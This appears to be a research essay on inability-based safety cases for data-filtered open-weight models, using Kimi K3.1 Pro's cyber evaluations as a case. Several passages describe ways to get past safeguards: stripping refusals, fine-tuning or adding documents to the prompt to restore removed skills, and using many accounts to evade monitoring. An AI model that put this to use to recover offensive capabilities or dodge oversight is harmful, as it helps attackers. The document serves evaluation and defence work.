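*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps of an inability argument. A red team, which plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause harm with an unrestricted model. It then designs safer proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will keep failing for as long as people use it. The red team must also be about as good as real attackers at finding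 harmful strategies. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks.

Refusals are not evidence in this argument, because it assumes an attacker who has removed every restriction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) is unclear on this point. Its example of an "intrinsic" argument uses evidence that a system refuses harmful requests to support the claim that the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal training changes what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, so it can't support a claim that strong.

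For a filtered model, the inability argument comes down to four claims:

1. The filter removed the material from every stage of training.
2. The finished model lacks the ability.
3. The ability stays absent after a stated amount of search and training.
4. Information from outside does not restore it.

To show that the material is gone, a developer would need to measure the filter's recall on documents that people had labeled independently, and estimate how much target text got through, for example by auditing a random sample of the documents the filter kept. The audit should also cover fine-tuning examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning tasks, since any of these can teach what the pretraining text left out. Small leaks matter because the experiments with school word problems showed that reinforcement learning can build on even a little exposure.

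As evidence that the ability is absent, the developer would first compare the filtered model with its unfiltered twin on open-ended questions, with many attempts at each question. The developer would also run the retraining test for suppressed abilities, because a low score alone doesn't show that an ability is absent.

The claim that the ability stays absent means little unless the developer states how many scored answers, how much compute and how expert a scorer the tests allowed. The number of training steps is a poor measure of these limits because an attacker can convert a model into a form that learns faster, as Rosati and colleagues showed.

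The claim about outside information is the hardest to defend. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the right abstract, so the claim is false for simple facts that someone can look up. A developer might defend the narrower claim that the filtered model adds little for people who already have the documents. To test this, researchers could give the documents to three groups of volunteers, one with no model, one with the filtered model and one with its unfiltered twin, then compare how well each group does on a harmless proxy task.

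The four claims overlap. If a model still failed after a very large search with access to every relevant document, it would hardly matter how much text the filter had missed. But nobody can try every attack, and a thorough filter gives some reason to expect that untried attacks would fail too.

### What zero successes can prove

Much of the evidence for inability consists of failures, so it matters how much a run of failures can rule out. Suppose an evaluator draws n independent answers and none is correct. A model that succeeds with probability p would produce this result with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

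p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 failures, p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, so someone who made 100,000 attempts could expect up to 30 successes.

| Answers drawn, all wrong | Upper limit on p | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
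| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.3 |

A safety case has to rely on the limit on the success rate p, even though p itself may be far lower or practically zero. Establishing a low limit takes a lot of sampling. To keep an attacker's chance of at least one success in B attempts below q, p has to be below about q/B, so the evaluator needs about 3B/q failures. For 100,000 attempts and a 1% chance, that is 30 million failures. Checking that many answers is feasible with a program but not with a panel of experts.

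The same formula applies to auditing a filter. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and find none on the removed subject, up to 0.03% of the kept documents could still be about it, or 30,000 in a corpus of 100 million.

The real limit can be higher than the formula implies. If an evaluator draws 100 answers to each of 100 questions and all 10,000 are wrong, the formula limits the average success rate to 0.03%. But each question was tried only 100 times, so the success rate on any one of them could be as high as 3%, and an attacker may need only one answer. The limit also doubles if the scorer misses half of the correct answers.

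Above all, the limit applies only to the model as it was during sampling. Reinforcement learning changes the success rate, p. It took Qu's Gemma model from no successes in 9,600 attempts to 47.6% accuracy. An evaluator can treat whole training runs as attempts, but each run is expensive. Even after twenty failed runs, the success rate could be as high as 14% per run, and that limit holds only for attacks similar to the ones tried.

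A score of zero can depend heavily on the choice of test, as it did for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. By the formula, K3's success rate on tasks like these could be up to 7%.

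*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, which has the same goal but uses different software. Moonshot's test allowed three attempts, but three attempts at 7% each would succeed only about 20% of the time, so the tasks or conditions must also have been easier for K3. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

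### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a rare case in which a developer filtered the data for a leading open-weight model and published a comparison with an unfiltered version. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 post-trained with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it that skill. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data, which is used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

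Moonshot then ran the released model and a version trained without these removals on an internal test based on real, recently disclosed flaws. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had up to three attempts. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, adds that there were no strict limits on time or length, and warns against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks.

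| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts | Equivalent on a 21-task test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 |

The last column is an inference. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, filtering changed the score by two tasks. If filtering made no difference and the six failures were split at random between the two versions, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about a third of the time. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

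Even if we take the scores at face value, the removals reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by only about a sixth. The other five-sixths came without the material that Moonshot removed. That may be a case of assembling, in which practice at ordinary programming built up a skill that the filter was meant to keep out, or it may be leakage. K3 had also finished training before these removals, so any security knowledge it had was presumably still in the weights. Moonshot's comparison can't separate these explanations, and it tests filtering in the later stages of training, not a model that never read about the subject.

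A few more attempts might also close the gap. If every task were equally hard, the scores would imply a success rate per attempt of 54% without filtering and 43% with it, and the filtered model would reach the unfiltered model's 90.5% in its fifth attempt. If success rates were spread evenly across tasks, as in the earlier example, it would need about seven attempts. More attempts would not help with tasks that filtering had made practically impossible, and Moonshot's scores don't show whether any such tasks exist.

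According to AsiaOne, Moonshot aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard compares the model with others, so even a very capable model can meet it. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months, according to Maier. Moonshot is therefore not making an inability argument, and a model that solves 81% of such tasks could not support one.

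In December, the UK AI Security Institute published the first independent results for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June 2026, on three simulated company networks. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), K3.1 Pro broke through the first network in three of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of 10. K3.1 Pro broke through a harder network once in 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 never did.

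Neither model got through the hardest network in 12 attempts. By the formula above, K3.1 Pro's success rate there could still be as high as 22%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the task was possible. These results fit Moonshot's claim that it is some months behind the closed models, but they are further evidence that filtering left much offensive skill in place. AISI did not test exploit writing, so its results are not a check on Moonshot's 81% figure.

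AISI ran the model as released, without further training. The weights are now on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, but there appears to be no public test of whether fine-tuning or search can recover the missing 9.5 points. Antipov notes that nobody knows how hard this would be.

The nearest evidence comes from another model. A promotional article by 机器之心, *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026), reports that a Chinese team trained DeepSeek V4.1 Flash further for security work and raised its success rate on a public exploit test to 24.3%. That is nearly 60% above the original model's rate, which implies the original scored about 15%. The gain may have come from supplied examples, feedback scores or both, and DeepSeek's model is not known to have had a similar filter. The result shows what a specialist team can add to an open-weight model, but it is only weak evidence about search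 on a filtered one.

### Hosted models and open weights

The same test results can support a stronger safety case for a hosted model than for an open-weight one. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, points out that the developer of a hosted model can still change or withdraw it after release.

A developer that controls access can use a limit on p to limit harm. Suppose 10,000 failed samples have shown that p is at most 3 in 10,000, and the service closes an account after 100 suspicious requests. An attacker with one account can then expect at most 0.03 successes. But the case depends on the developer noticing the attempts, and requests for component skills may look harmless. Someone with 1,000 accounts could also expect up to 30 successes.

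Access control also helps only if the developer uses it. AISI accessed K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's hosted service, and the model refused none of the tasks. Faisal reports that each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a one-in-ten success rate means about $420 per success, which would not deter a serious attacker.

With open weights, the attacker decides how many attempts to make, and the developer learns nothing from the failed ones. A safety case therefore has to rest on limits other than access to the model, such as scarce text, slow experiments or the lack of a good way to score attempts. Filtering leaves these obstacles in place, but the developer can't control how long they last. A stronger model released later might be able to score the attempts or write the missing text.

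The time span also differs between hosted and open-weight models. *Safety Cases* asks whether the model will stay incapable throughout the "deployment window". A developer that hosts its model can end that window the day a new attack works. For open weights, the window ends only when the model no longer gives anyone an advantage, probably because other developers have published stronger models without the filter. At the current pace, that may not take long. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. A filter that keeps a model incapable for only a year could therefore still be worth having.

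### Filtering as one layer, and why O'Brien now thinks it is insufficient

The original case for filtering was that it withstood retraining far better than earlier safeguards, which failed almost at once. University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes the filtered models of *Deep Ignorance* as more than ten times as resistant to retraining as models protected by the best earlier methods. The senior author, Yarin Gal, called the study a significant step toward models that developers can release without raising the risk of misuse. Stephen Casper, a co-author, described filtering as a way to balance safety with openness.

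That case still holds within its limits. Filtering reduced general ability only slightly and meant attackers needed material that many of them don't have. The paper itself recommended combining filtering with other defenses.

Some public claims overstated the results. Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team's own fine-tuning improved the model's biology scores, though not to the unfiltered model's level. Later work has restored filtered models much faster by other measures.

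In late 2026, Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune on the relevant data or put it in the prompt. O'Brien worried that the paper had made filtering look better than it is by stressing what the method could do rather than how an attacker would get around it. On this view, aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold up as models improve.

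O'Brien's change of mind is mostly about outside information. The team used to think that a model adds little when a person could search and read without it. O'Brien now considers that view a mistake shaped by the chatbots of 2025. O'Brien can program without agents, but having them work around the clock still greatly speeds up the research. Someone who has the right documents may likewise gain a lot from a model that can read hundreds of them, combine the details and carry out the steps.

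This is a serious objection because it applies even if the model never regains the removed knowledge in its weights. But the example is one researcher's experience with programming, where information is plentiful and a computer can check the work within seconds. It is weaker evidence about laboratory work, where a model can't make thousands of attempts overnight. The trial with three groups of volunteers would test the objection directly.

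O'Brien instead wants a method that stops an open-weight model from learning the dangerous subject or reasoning about it in context, and expects this to require new science rather than more of the known techniques. No method described so far achieves this. DETER only slowed relearning, and fine-tuning undid circuit breaking. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved technical problems, from training data to monitoring after release, and find little research on safety tools made specifically for open weights.

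The two positions are compatible, since a useful layer can be insufficient by itself. But describing filtering as one of several layers is less reassuring when the weights are open. A hosted service can add monitoring, account limits and refusals. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals and most other safeguards built into the model, which leaves filtering and any protections outside the model. Those protections include the basic security controls that the UK's cybersecurity agency advises organizations to invest in. A developer of open weights who counts filtering as a layer should therefore name the other layers that would remain after an attack.

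### A test plan

A developer could test all four claims in one set of experiments, either publicly with a harmless subject or privately with the real one.

1. Write down the claim before testing. It might be that someone with the weights, 100,000 scored answers and $10,000 of computing, but none of the removed text, can close less than a fifth of the gap to the unfiltered twin. A separate claim should cover searchers who have documents.
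2. Train the twin on the full data, with the same number of tokens and the same post-training apart from the filter. If that costs too much at full size, train pairs at several smaller sizes. Extrapolating from them is risky, because studies disagree about whether filters become harder or easier to undo as models grow.
3. Divide the questions. The scorer uses some, and the rest stay hidden until the end. The two sets should share no facts, and there should be separate results for facts, methods and complete tasks. With 1,000 held-out questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With 21, it would be about 11.
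4. Test the component skills before any search, both alone and within complete tasks. If the filtered model has all of them and only the combination is rare, the developer should expect search to have a good chance.
5. Run each kind of search on both models, with the same budget and at least five repetitions.
6. Repeat the searches with shuffled scores as a control. For training methods, also repeat them on weights converted to learn faster.

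The table shows the comparisons to run.

| Method | What the searcher receives | What recovery by the filtered model would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Right-or-wrong scores | Correct answers were rare but within reach |
| Evolutionary search | Right-or-wrong scores, then partial credit | Better answers can be reached in small steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Right-or-wrong scores, then partial credit | The model had the skill or could build it from its parts |
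| Preference training | Choices between the model's own answers | Ratings can pick out correct answers |
| Documents in the prompt | A fixed set of relevant texts | The missing knowledge is easy to import |
| Fine-tuning on removed text | A fixed number of tokens | Search has to compete with this price |

Any judge model that awards partial credit should be trained on data filtered in the same way as the data for the model under test. Comparing the results with those from a second run that uses an unfiltered judge would show how much the unfiltered judge's knowledge contributes.

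For each method, the developer would report the recovered share,

R = (S − F)/(U − F),

where F is the filtered model's held-out score before the search, S is its score afterward and U is the twin's score before any search. If the filtered model rises from 10% to 25% and the twin started at 60%, R is 15/50, or 30%, and the example claim in step 1 has failed. The twin's score after the same search matters as well. If it rises to 75%, the filter still costs an attacker 50 points, even though the search has undone part of the original loss. The developer should also publish how many scored answers each model needed to reach the same level, since an attacker would choose the cheapest method.

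Moonshot could begin with the two versions of K3.1 Pro it has already trained. It would probably need more than 21 tasks. It would have to keep the unfiltered version private, but it could let an outside evaluator such as AISI run the comparison. That would show whether the 9.5-point difference remains after a few more attempts, a few hundred examples or a modest amount of reinforcement learning. To find out what filtering does to a model that never learned the subject, Moonshot would need to filter the next model's pretraining text as well, and train an unfiltered twin from the start.
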